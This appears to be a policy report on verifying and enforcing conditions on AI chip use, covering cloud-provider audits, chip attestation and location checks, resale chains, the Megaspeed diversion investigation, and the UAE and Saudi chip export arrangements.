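An auditor can examine material that the provider has promised not to inspect. To check a reported training run, the auditor would first compare the provider's bill with the tenant's training logs. If the billed usage could have supplied 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the logs account for only 7 × 10²⁵, the tenant has to explain the difference. The auditor would then interview the engineers and review the code, the list of datasets and the settings.

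The tenant could still have prepared false logs. Repeating part of the training is a stronger check. Developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, so the auditor can start from one copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next copy. To repeat a randomly chosen 0.1% of the run above, the auditor would need 1,000 H100s for about three and a half days. That is affordable next to the roughly $170 million that chip rental cost for the full run. The match won't be exact, because chips do the arithmetic in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept.

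The main drawback of a 2023 method for verifying training data, according to Heim and colleagues, is that the developer must share sensitive data with the verifier. A developer might share that data with a government inspector working inside its building, but it would be far less willing to share it with its cloud provider. Such an audit also covers only the run that the developer disclosed.

RAND has outlined several ways to organize outside checks on developers' security. The government could set and enforce standards for high-risk developers, or authorize developers that want to sell to federal agencies. Companies could also form a body that certifies its members. An infrastructure condition would fit best with government-enforced standards, because the agency that issues the license or lease could name the standard and approve the assessors. An industry body could start sooner, but its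 members would pay for their own certificates.

### Evidence signed by the chip

An attestation from a chip lets a verifier check a fact without relying on the operator's account of it. The chip leaves the factory with a secret key that its owner can't read. The verifier requests an attestation by sending the chip a random number. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and certain settings, combines it with the random number and signs the result with its key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old attestation.

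Data center operators can use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a generally available monitoring service, to check that a chip is genuine and its firmware is intact. The service doesn't identify the model someone is training on the chip.

Confidential computing could go further. An H100 can run a program in a protected area whose contents even the data center's staff can't read. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it ran a required safety test:

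1. The evaluator writes the test program and gives its fingerprint to the agency.
2. The developer loads the program and its encrypted model into the protected area.
3. The program runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement with the score and the fingerprints of both the program and the model.
4. The agency checks the signature and confirms that the developer used the right test.
5. When the developer releases the model, an inspector compares its fingerprint with the one in the statement.

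The evaluator never receives the weights, and the developer can't change the score. Heim and colleagues found that several organizations were working on such audits of finished models in 2024, but that there was less work on auditing training. They cautioned that nobody had fully validated the techniques in commercial use. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building the techniques into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

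Any change to a model also produces a new fingerprint, even if the model behaves almost identically. Developers often compress a model or make small corrections before release, so the agency would have to require a new test each time or accept the developer's explanation. A signed result can't show that the developer disclosed every test it ran. Researchers have repeatedly broken into protected areas on machines they could physically handle, so the evidence is stronger when the developer rents the chips than when it owns them.

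Confidential computing can make it harder for a provider to monitor its tenants, because the protection that lets a tenant prove one fact about its work also hides the rest. Rental records would still show the maximum compute a tenant could have used, but the provider could lose some more detailed measurements. Regulators who want tenants to use confidential computing should also require them to sign statements about their total compute and type of work.

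### Where the chips are

Export licenses restrict where chips may go, and a chip can help confirm its own location. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes software that customers can install to estimate a chip's rough location by communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features than earlier generations.

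The method depends on the speed of light. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometers between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore sends a request and gets the chip's signed answer 4 milliseconds later, the chip is within 400 kilometers. It could be in the Malaysian state of Johor, as its license requires, but it can't be in China. Cable detours and equipment delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A slow answer is therefore inconclusive, because somebody may have moved the chip or the connection may just be bad.

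Nvidia presented its software in December 2025 as an optional way for operators to keep their chips running well, and a smuggler is unlikely to install it.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. Commerce could choose location signals or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill doesn't require surprise inspections, so an operator could prepare for a visit. The objection is fair for a bill about smuggling, because chips are easy to move.

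Companies and lawmakers disagree about whether tracking chips by their signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. But the company was already promoting chip location to its customers as a convenience, which makes it hard to believe that country-level checks are impossible.

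As of December 5, 2026, the bill had not become law. It was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding chip measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls this the first sign of his support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days.

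Even a perfect location check would help only with conditions on where chips are. The check would return the same result for a chip in Johor whether its user is a Malaysian bank or a developer logging in from Beijing, and whether or not that user has tested its model.

### Which duties a provider can confirm

The table applies these methods to the main duties that a condition might place on a tenant.

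| Duty | What the provider can confirm | What needs an outside inspector | What rests on the tenant's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Security of its own building and network; amount of data leaving | The tenant's software, account permissions and staff checks; the provider's own claims | Whether copies exist elsewhere |
| Test the model before release | That the evaluator's account had access, if the test ran on its machines | The quality of the test and its results | Whether the tenant supplied the right version and disclosed its other tests |
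| Give notice of a large training run | Chips, hours and probably the type of work at its own sites | The total across providers | Plans for future runs; use of undisclosed chips |
| Keep logs of what AI agents do | That stored files exist, if the tenant keeps them there | Whether the logs are readable and match other records | Whether the tenant recorded everything |
| Report incidents | Complaints from victims and some unusual traffic | The cause and the extent of the harm | Incidents that only the tenant noticed |

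Providers are most useful for notice of large training runs, because their billing records show how much compute a tenant has used. They are least useful for safety tests, since a dangerous-capability test may take a tiny fraction of the compute used in training and looks like ordinary inference from outside.

A provider can only partly check a tenant's security. It might notice terabytes leaving its data center, but customers move large files for legitimate reasons, and encryption hides the contents. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but not expert ones such as state-backed groups. A provider also has an interest in rating its own security favorably, so the assessor should inspect the provider's share of the security along with the tenant's.

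A provider can enforce duties that it can't verify itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold chips until the customer proves it has notified the government of a large training run. The provider could likewise require a security or testing certificate, checking only that it is genuine and current. The agency would then rely on evaluators to establish the facts and on the provider to refuse customers who lack a certificate.

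### Providers that invest in their tenants

A provider that reports a tenant may lose rental income. At $2 per chip-hour, 40,000 H100s bring in about $173 million in 90 days. Some providers have also invested in AI developers. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. If a reported violation delayed the tenant's next model, the provider's investment would fall in value. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining such partnerships.

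A provider can depend financially on a tenant without owning a stake in it. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. A company in that position would hesitate to cut off its main customer over a late test report.

A provider may also compete with its tenant. Google invests in Anthropic but also competes with it, so a rule that gave Google detailed readings from Anthropic's training runs would give information to a competitor. Regulators have to prevent a provider from learning too much about a tenant as well as from being too lenient with it.

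Both problems are smaller if the provider has little to decide. A provider that must report the chip-hours used by every customer above a threshold has less room for favoritism than one that must report "suspicious" training. The agency can compare those figures with the tenant's own report and fine the provider for omissions. When a judgment is unavoidable, such as whether an odd pattern of use was training, an outside inspector not chosen by the provider should make it.

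### Developers that run their own data centers

When a developer such as Google or Meta trains in its own data centers, no separate company bills it or can refuse it service. Heim and colleagues propose giving such a developer a cloud provider's duties as well. This would close the legal gap, but the agency would then receive two reports from the same company, and if one is false, the other may be false in the same way.

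Some outsiders still have useful records. The chip supplier knows how many chips it delivered, and the electric utility knows how much power the site draws. Including servers and cooling, 40,000 H100s need roughly 50 to 60 megawatts. If a developer declares 10,000 chips at a site that draws that much, an inspector should ask why. These records indicate the size of the cluster, but not whether it is training a model or running a busy chatbot.

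To check training in a developer's own data center, the agency would need its own equipment or people inside. The developer controls every machine there, so it could alter ordinary readings more easily than a cloud tenant could. The probes that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, or readings signed by the chip, would be much more useful here than in a commercial cloud, but neither is ready for use across a whole data center. Until they are, a condition on a developer's own site should include a right for inspectors to enter without notice, examine the training logs and question the staff, with legal protection for employees who report violations.

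## What happens to conditions when chips or computing time are resold

A developer that owns its data center deals with the agency directly, but many chips pass through several companies before anyone trains a model on them. The first buyer may accept every condition in a license and then rent the machines to a company that has never seen the license. Whether the conditions bind that company depends on whether the law attaches them to the chip, the land or the party that signed for them.

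### Duties attached to chips, land and contracts

The EAR apply to an advanced American chip abroad no matter who owns it, and they prohibit anyone from knowingly buying, financing, servicing or using an illegally exported chip. The conditions of a particular license may not carry over to a new owner, because they bind the exporter and the companies that received them in writing. A later buyer may therefore have to obey the general rules but not the extra conditions that BIS wrote for the first buyer. If the resale needs its own license, BIS can impose those conditions again.

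A permit condition normally binds whoever owns the land, including a later buyer, but it stops applying to chips that the owner moves to another site. A lease binds the company that signed it. If that company transfers the whole lease, the new tenant generally takes on the duties that concern the property. If it sublets, it remains responsible, and the subtenant usually owes the landowner nothing directly. The subtenant still has a reason to comply with the main lease, because it would normally lose its space if the landowner ended that lease.

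An ordinary contract binds only the parties to it, unless a flow-down clause extends the duty to their customers.

| Kind of duty | If the owner sells the chips | If the owner rents out computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Export rule | Binds the new owner | Applies only if the rule covers that use, as § 744.24 does |
| Permit condition | Stays with the old site | Binds the building's owner, who has to control the customers |
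| Lease term | Stays with the company that signed | Stays with the company that signed |
| Contract duty | Binds the buyer only through a flow-down clause | Binds the customer only through a flow-down clause |

### One batch of chips in four hands

Suppose an American server maker gets a license in 2027 to sell 2,000 H100s to an operator in Johor, Malaysia. The license requires the operator to screen users, list its customers every six months and ask BIS before reselling the chips. The operator leases the machines to a Singapore reseller but keeps running them in Johor. The reseller rents 1,000 of the chips, more than the November rule's limit of about 760, to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. Engineers at the Chinese parent company then log in and train a model.

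| Step | Whom the rules bind | Who would know of a breach | Who must report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the operator | The server maker, by the license; the operator, by the conditions it received | Both companies, and BIS if it inspects | The operator, if the breach concerns its customer list |
| Lease to the reseller | The operator, as before; the reseller, by the EAR and its lease | The operator | The operator, which must list the reseller |
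| Rental to the subsidiary | The operator, which needs a license if it knows who the customer is; the reseller, by its lease | The reseller, which has the customer's papers | The reseller, but only to the operator and only if the lease says so |
| Use by the parent | The operator, as before; the parent only if it signed something | The subsidiary, and perhaps the reseller from log-in records | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

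If the lease gave the reseller control of the machines, BIS might treat it as an in-country transfer, which would need its own license. BIS would have a weaker case if the operator kept control and the reseller only sold computing time.

The export duty is most likely to fail at the rental to the subsidiary. If a data center's use changes in this way, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the data center's operator or another "party making the transfer" to get a license. The reseller doesn't own the chips or run the site, and it could argue that it transfers nothing. So the only companies that need a license may be ones that, unlike the reseller, don't know the customer. The operator has to investigate indirect customers, but it may not have the knowledge that the rule requires if the reseller shows it convincing false papers.

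The parent's log-ins don't create a new license requirement, because the subsidiary already counted as Chinese.

US export law mostly lets companies decide whether to report their own violations, although BIS reduces penalties for those that do. A license condition that requires reporting therefore adds a duty that the general rules lack.

### The same chips with a duty to test models

Suppose the license also requires the operator to ensure that an independent evaluator tests certain models before release. The usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would be too high to be useful, since all 2,000 chips running at 40% of peak speed would need four years to reach it. BIS instead sets the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. The parent's 1,000 chips reach about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so its model should be tested.

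| Company | Why it would have to arrange a test | How the duty could lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The license | It has no model and no right to demand one from a customer |
| Reseller | A clause in its lease | The operator leaves the clause out |
| Subsidiary | A clause in its rental contract | The reseller leaves the clause out |
| Parent | Only a promise of its own | It never signed, and it decides when to release the model |

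The headquarters rule doesn't depend on these contracts, so § 744.24 applies to the operator even if its lease has no clause about Chinese customers. But no general export rule requires a test, so one missing clause can free everyone further down the chain from having to run one. The operator would then be violating its license but couldn't fix the problem.

Even if every contract contains the clause, the duty can end with the subsidiary, because its parent is a legally separate company. The parent can download the weights, train the model further on Chinese chips and release it under its own name. BIS could ask the subsidiary for the test report, but the subsidiary may have closed by then.

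To prevent this, the reseller could refuse to open the account until the parent company signs the testing clause. The clause should continue after the rental ends, because a developer may release its model months later. The evaluator could also test the model on the rented chips before the weights leave the data center, and the operator would block large outgoing transfers until it received a certificate. This would work better than trying to enforce the clause against the parent afterward, though the test wouldn't cover changes the parent made after the transfer.

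### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

The best-known case of chips that may have been diverted after a sale involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information, a technology news site, puts the chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. These figures come from journalists, and no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

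The government's actions are better documented. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports an in-person check at Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, with local police taking part. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

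On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand now need a license for anything covered by the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual instance of it. BIS can list a company because of what it might do, so the listing doesn't show whether any chips were diverted.

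One of the seven, Apex, is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026), which also describes billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals. Renting chips that stayed in Southeast Asia could have been legal at the time, so the payments alone don't show smuggling.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete count would reveal any missing chips, but Megaspeed is the law firm's client, so investigators would need to check the count themselves. Singapore's prime minister said the country is continuing its own investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed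 after US blacklisting* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had not said so publicly before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible but was still investigating.

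Huang also described Nvidia's attempts to check the shipments. Data centers often keep new computers in boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed didn't want it to look inside all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Megaspeed's statement was about US inspections, so it could be true even if the company obstructed Nvidia. Boxed chips also hinder remote checks, because a chip can't confirm its location without power.

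Huang learned of the US investigation in 2024, at least five months before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. A seller's liability for what later happens to its chips often depends on what it knew, so Nvidia's knowledge during that period matters. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials told the company.

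### A lawful rental in Indonesia

In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott listed smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and "remote access workarounds" together as ways to evade or violate the controls. He also expressed concern about Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Smuggling was already illegal, but renting chips abroad was generally lawful until November 2026.

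*The Wall Street Journal* traced one such rental in November 2025. Aivres, a California server maker, sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat put the racks in a Jakarta data center for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai AI startup. At the time, BIS wasn't enforcing a license requirement for ordinary chip sales to Indonesia, and the newspaper reported no military or weapons use that would have triggered the May 2025 guidance.

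The chips have a TPP of about 36,000 each and roughly 83 million in total, about seven times the limit in the November rule. To keep that much access now, INF Tech would need its supplier to have a license. In 2025 nobody in the chain had to apply for one, so BIS had no opportunity to require security measures or model tests.

### Mergers, bankruptcies, used chips and short rentals

When a buyer acquires all the shares in an operator, the operator keeps its chips and contracts, so there may be no transfer for BIS to license. If the buyer purchases the chips instead, they go to a new user, and in Malaysia that transfer now requires a license unless the buyer is American. A condition should cover a change of control as well as a sale of equipment. The operator should also have to recheck its customers when their owners change, since a new parent company can make a customer Chinese under the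 ultimate-parent test.

In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates that listed companies own at least half of. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) puts that rule on hold until January 10, 2027. Until then, BIS generally has to list each affiliate by name, as it did with Megaspeed's companies. An owner can register a new company much faster than four or five departments can agree to list it. The chip rules also have a separate test based on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. That test still applies, but it doesn't help when the parent is in Singapore.

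Bankruptcy weakens contractual duties more than regulatory ones. In the United States, a bankrupt company can often reject a contract that both sides still have to perform, leaving the other side with a claim for damages. A customer could escape a testing clause this way, and the provider might recover only a fraction of its loss, without the test ever being done. A bankrupt company generally still has to obey export rules and building permits. Other countries have their own insolvency laws, so BIS can't assume that a Malaysian court would give its conditions the same protection.

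Lenders also take AI chips as security for loans. If an operator in Johor failed, its lender might want to sell the chips quickly to the highest bidder. The sale could need a BIS license, and a good loan agreement would include a clause on this. A liquidator could also sell the developer's model weights. Since weights no longer have their own export classification, a duty to protect them might exist only in contracts that the bankruptcy had disrupted.

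Used chips still need export licenses because their TPP doesn't fall with age. They are harder to track than new chips because an operator that bought 2,000 chips in one order may sell them in dozens of small lots, sometimes through repair shops and dealers. A sale between two American companies needs no export license, so BIS may have no record of a buyer who later ships the chips abroad. A security condition on valuable model weights should remain in force after the owner sells the chips that trained them.

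Customer checks are expensive relative to the revenue from a short rental. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for three days at $2 per chip-hour, the provider earns $144,000, and a $50,000 investigation like the one suggested for Larkfield would take more than a third of it. Providers could solve this by approving regular customers once a year and rechecking them when their ownership changes. Reports to BIS should list everyone who used the chips during the period, because a list of current customers would miss a three-day rental that began and ended between reports.

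### How to keep duties in force after resale

Defense contractors already use flow-down clauses for security. The Pentagon requires companies that handle certain sensitive information to include its cybersecurity clause in subcontracts involving that information. Subcontractors must report any breach directly to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Chip licenses could similarly require resellers to report directly to BIS. In the Johor example, the reseller would then have to tell BIS about the Chinese customer even if the operator preferred not to know.

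Flow-down clauses become less reliable as the chain of contracts gets longer. If each company has a 90% chance of including the clause correctly, a chain of three contracts will have it in all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). BIS could improve those odds by publishing standard wording and requiring the operator to collect a signed copy from every reseller and large customer. The wording should let BIS enforce the duty directly and let the operator cut off a customer that refuses to comply.

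Requiring consent to transfer lets the government stop a bad sale before it happens. Countries that buy American weapons through the US government already need its permission to pass them on. BIS can require a license for a resale within Malaysia, but many resales between local companies in France or Japan need none. A consent condition could fill that gap for chips covered by a license. It would suit sales and long leases better than cloud computing, because a 90-day review is impractical for a three-day rental.

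A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) proposed combining a registry with random inspections. Suppose the operator in Johor should have 250 servers but has secretly sold ten. An inspector who opened 50 boxes or racks at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector should read the serial number from the chip itself where possible, because smugglers can change labels. In a case the Justice Department announced in 2025, prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

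Investigators could also use a registry to find where a missing chip left the supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, investigators would have more than 7,300 serial numbers to trace. But a registry records who owns a chip, not who rents it, so it would have listed the chips INF Tech rented as being in Jakarta, where they were supposed to be.

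The exporters' reports under the November rule cover deliveries to American-owned companies, but not every later customer. BIS could fill this gap by requiring both sides to report every resale, and every rental above the TPP limit. If the operator reports leasing 2,000 chips and the reseller reports receiving 1,500, BIS could investigate the difference. Two companies working together could still submit matching false reports, so BIS would also need to compare the reports with bills and inspect some sites.

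Making the first seller liable for later diversion would give Nvidia a strong reason to choose its customers carefully. Nvidia knows more about the market than BIS does, and it can refuse future sales. But Huang acknowledged in testimony not telling Nvidia's board or the government about a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, which is a reason not to leave the checks entirely to the seller's judgment.

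Nvidia says it can't control the supply chain after the sale. That argument is partly persuasive when a buyer's customer lies to everyone. If Nvidia had to pay for every smuggled chip regardless of fault, it might sell only to a few giant cloud companies, and honest smaller operators would lose access. A fairer rule would require a seller that sees warning signs, such as a buyer's refusal to open its boxes, to stop deliveries and tell BIS within days, and would penalize sellers that ignore those signs.

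Such liability would still be a poor way to enforce a testing duty. Nvidia can count boxes or ask who bought them, but it can't tell any better than the operator whether a developer tested its model. BIS should put that duty on the developer and make the operator withhold computing time until the developer has agreed to it in writing.

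## The data center agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In the Gulf, the US government negotiated with a few large buyers and the states behind them, so it could set conditions more easily than it can with an unknown reseller in Johor. The main buyers are G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Exporters have needed licenses to send advanced chips to both countries since October 2023. The United States dropped that requirement for G42 in July 2026, about two months after the first batch of chips under a new agreement reached the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but it still requires licenses for exports to Humain.

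### Microsoft's investment in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. ThePrint describes G42, which had historic ties to China, as a focus of U.S. officials' fears that China would get American chips through the Middle East. The investment gave Microsoft some influence over the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI software on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed what Microsoft called a binding agreement, with assurances to the U.S. and UAE governments about security and responsible use.

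Neither company has published the agreement, but Smith described parts of it to Reuters a month later. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it wouldn't have to rely on Emirati courts. However, Microsoft would have to bring the case itself, against a company it partly owned.

Microsoft also needed export licenses for the chips in its own Emirati data centers. Axios reported in December 2024 that one license required Microsoft to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. This condition restricted access, and nothing in the report suggested that the license also covered how Microsoft's customers trained or tested models.

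### The May 2025 partnerships and the chips that followed

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE in May 2025. The United States and the UAE agreed on a 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi, beginning with 1 gigawatt, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42 would build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

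Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports a quota of 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20% for G42. Humain announced plans for 600,000 over three years. The US government's first approvals, on November 19, 2025, were much smaller, allowing G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is about eight times as fast as the 2020 A100 at 16-bit arithmetic.

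Microsoft has disclosed its licensed chip quantities in A100 equivalents, which makes them look larger than they are when compared with the November approvals. The table converts Microsoft's figures to GB300s and shows how long each batch would take to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a single cluster at 40% of peak speed.

| Approval or plan | Quantity announced | In GB300s | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
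| Microsoft's licenses under President Biden | 21,500 A100s | 2,700 | 14 months |
| Microsoft's licenses of September 2025 | 60,400 A100s | 7,500 | 5 months |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 35,000 | 5 weeks |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 35,000 | 5 weeks |
| Reported annual quota for the UAE | 500,000 chips | 500,000 if all are GB300s | 2 to 3 days |

The November approvals were large enough to justify conditions on training, because each company could use its 35,000 chips to train a model above the usual threshold for extra scrutiny in little more than a month. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the approvals modest, since a 1-gigawatt data center needs roughly 500,000 chips and each company would get about 7% of that.

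The chips took months to arrive. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first batch under the agreement arrived in May 2026, but did not say how many chips it contained. Just Security also cites reports that the Commerce Department authorized sales only after pressing the UAE to honor its investment pledges. The department was therefore willing to withhold chips until a buyer's government kept its promises, at least those about investment.

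### What is known about the security requirements

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the November 2025 approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements." It adds that BIS was discussing the requirements with both companies and would monitor compliance continuously. The department published no list of the required measures, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble the security annex of the AI Diffusion Rule or any of RAND's security levels.

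G42 has its own compliance framework, called the Regulated Technology Environment. Morgan Lewis notes that certain Emirati companies, which it doesn't name, developed such frameworks to meet US requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. It expects these frameworks to influence what the US government asks of other companies in the region. Such a framework can give an assessor a useful list of measures to check, but a company can revise its own framework, and breaking it violates US law only if a license or regulation makes it binding.

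The government has not published the license conditions, the frequency of the reports or the names of any outside assessors. It also hasn't said whether G42 and Humain accepted the same terms, or whether either has to test models, protect weights to a particular standard or give notice of large training runs. Supporters of the agreements also want more openness. The Middle East Institute argues that publishing the requirements would give chipmakers and data center operators the certainty to invest, and would hold all trusted partners to the same standards. BIS could publish a standard set of conditions and keep only the site-specific details secret, which would avoid revealing prices or customers.

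### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. It put the country in A:5, alongside many of America's closest allies. That normally makes it much easier to import sensitive goods, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) limits the main benefits to organizations on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. The list has three groups that can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

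- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips they can buy. It also doesn't require them to protect model weights, test models or report their customers. Emirati agencies and the American companies can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) for other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras to guard a data center. Before an STA shipment, the recipient must sign a statement agreeing to follow US rules and provide records on request. The chips don't go through STA, so exporting a thermal camera can require more paperwork than exporting the chips.

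Buyers can't avoid the list by ordering through an approved company. Egan, Leiter and colleagues emphasize in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the final recipient and every end user must be on it, not just the purchaser. The EAR define an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. A tenant, such as a bank that rents computing time from G42, never receives a chip, so it probably isn't an end user and doesn't need to be on the list. If G42 gave the bank servers to run in the bank's own building, the bank probably would be an end user.

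Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications, have no guaranteed role in this decision, which can replace years of separate licenses. BIS will consider an applicant's compliance record, but the rule sets no minimum security standard. MGX, an Emirati investment company, still needs licenses, but the rule provides for a favorable review.

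G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027, to "become U.S. companies." Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define this phrase. A new Delaware holding company might be enough, or BIS might expect American owners and an American headquarters. Just Security cites reports of an Emirati promise that US investors would own most of G42. If that happened, American authorities would have more power over G42's owners and managers, but the data centers would still be in Abu Dhabi.

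The rule is also inconsistent about what happens if G42 becomes American by the deadline. BIS's introduction implies that the two companies have to reapply only if they miss the deadline. But under the note in the list itself, their authorization expires on that date unless BIS gives further notice. G42 would therefore be safer getting written confirmation from BIS even after moving its headquarters.

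### Earlier licenses and the chips already delivered

The July rule did not carry earlier license conditions over to new shipments. A supplier no longer needs a license to send a listed company as many chips as it orders, so BIS has no license to attach terms to. Just Security concludes that G42 can build some of the world's biggest data centers without the security conditions that applied to its earlier chips.

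Section 750.7(i), an older part of the EAR, releases exporters and foreign recipients from license conditions once the same goods can be shipped without a license. The conditions on chips that G42 and Microsoft had already received therefore ended on July 10, 2026, provided the chips were held by listed companies and had no unlisted end user. BIS can still punish violations from before that date. The first batch under the agreement had arrived only in May, so the conditions on those chips applied for about two months.

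Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check whether they can move existing licensed shipments and pending applications to a license exception. Doing so could spare companies the wait for a license and the conditions attached to it.

Promises made outside the licenses don't end automatically when a license does. These include Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42, which is a contract, and the May 2025 framework, which is an understanding between governments. BIS could also have asked G42 to keep its security measures in return for a place on the list, but the rule doesn't mention such a promise.

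If G42 loses its authorization in April 2027, section 750.7(i) would not revive the old conditions on chips it already has. BIS would have to negotiate new terms when G42 next wanted a license. G42 therefore has an incentive to buy as many chips as it can before the deadline.

### Which rules cover the UAE since November 2026

The July rule dealt with two classes of chips in separate paragraphs of the EAR. For the weaker class, BIS added the UAE by name to the list of destinations for which exports need a license. It made no such change for the most powerful chips. The law firm Covington explains that BIS relied instead on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which it was not enforcing in most countries but would continue to enforce in the UAE.

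Four months later, BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores the older license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds five countries. The UAE is not one of the five, and it had been out of D:4 since July, so D:4 coverage doesn't explain its omission.

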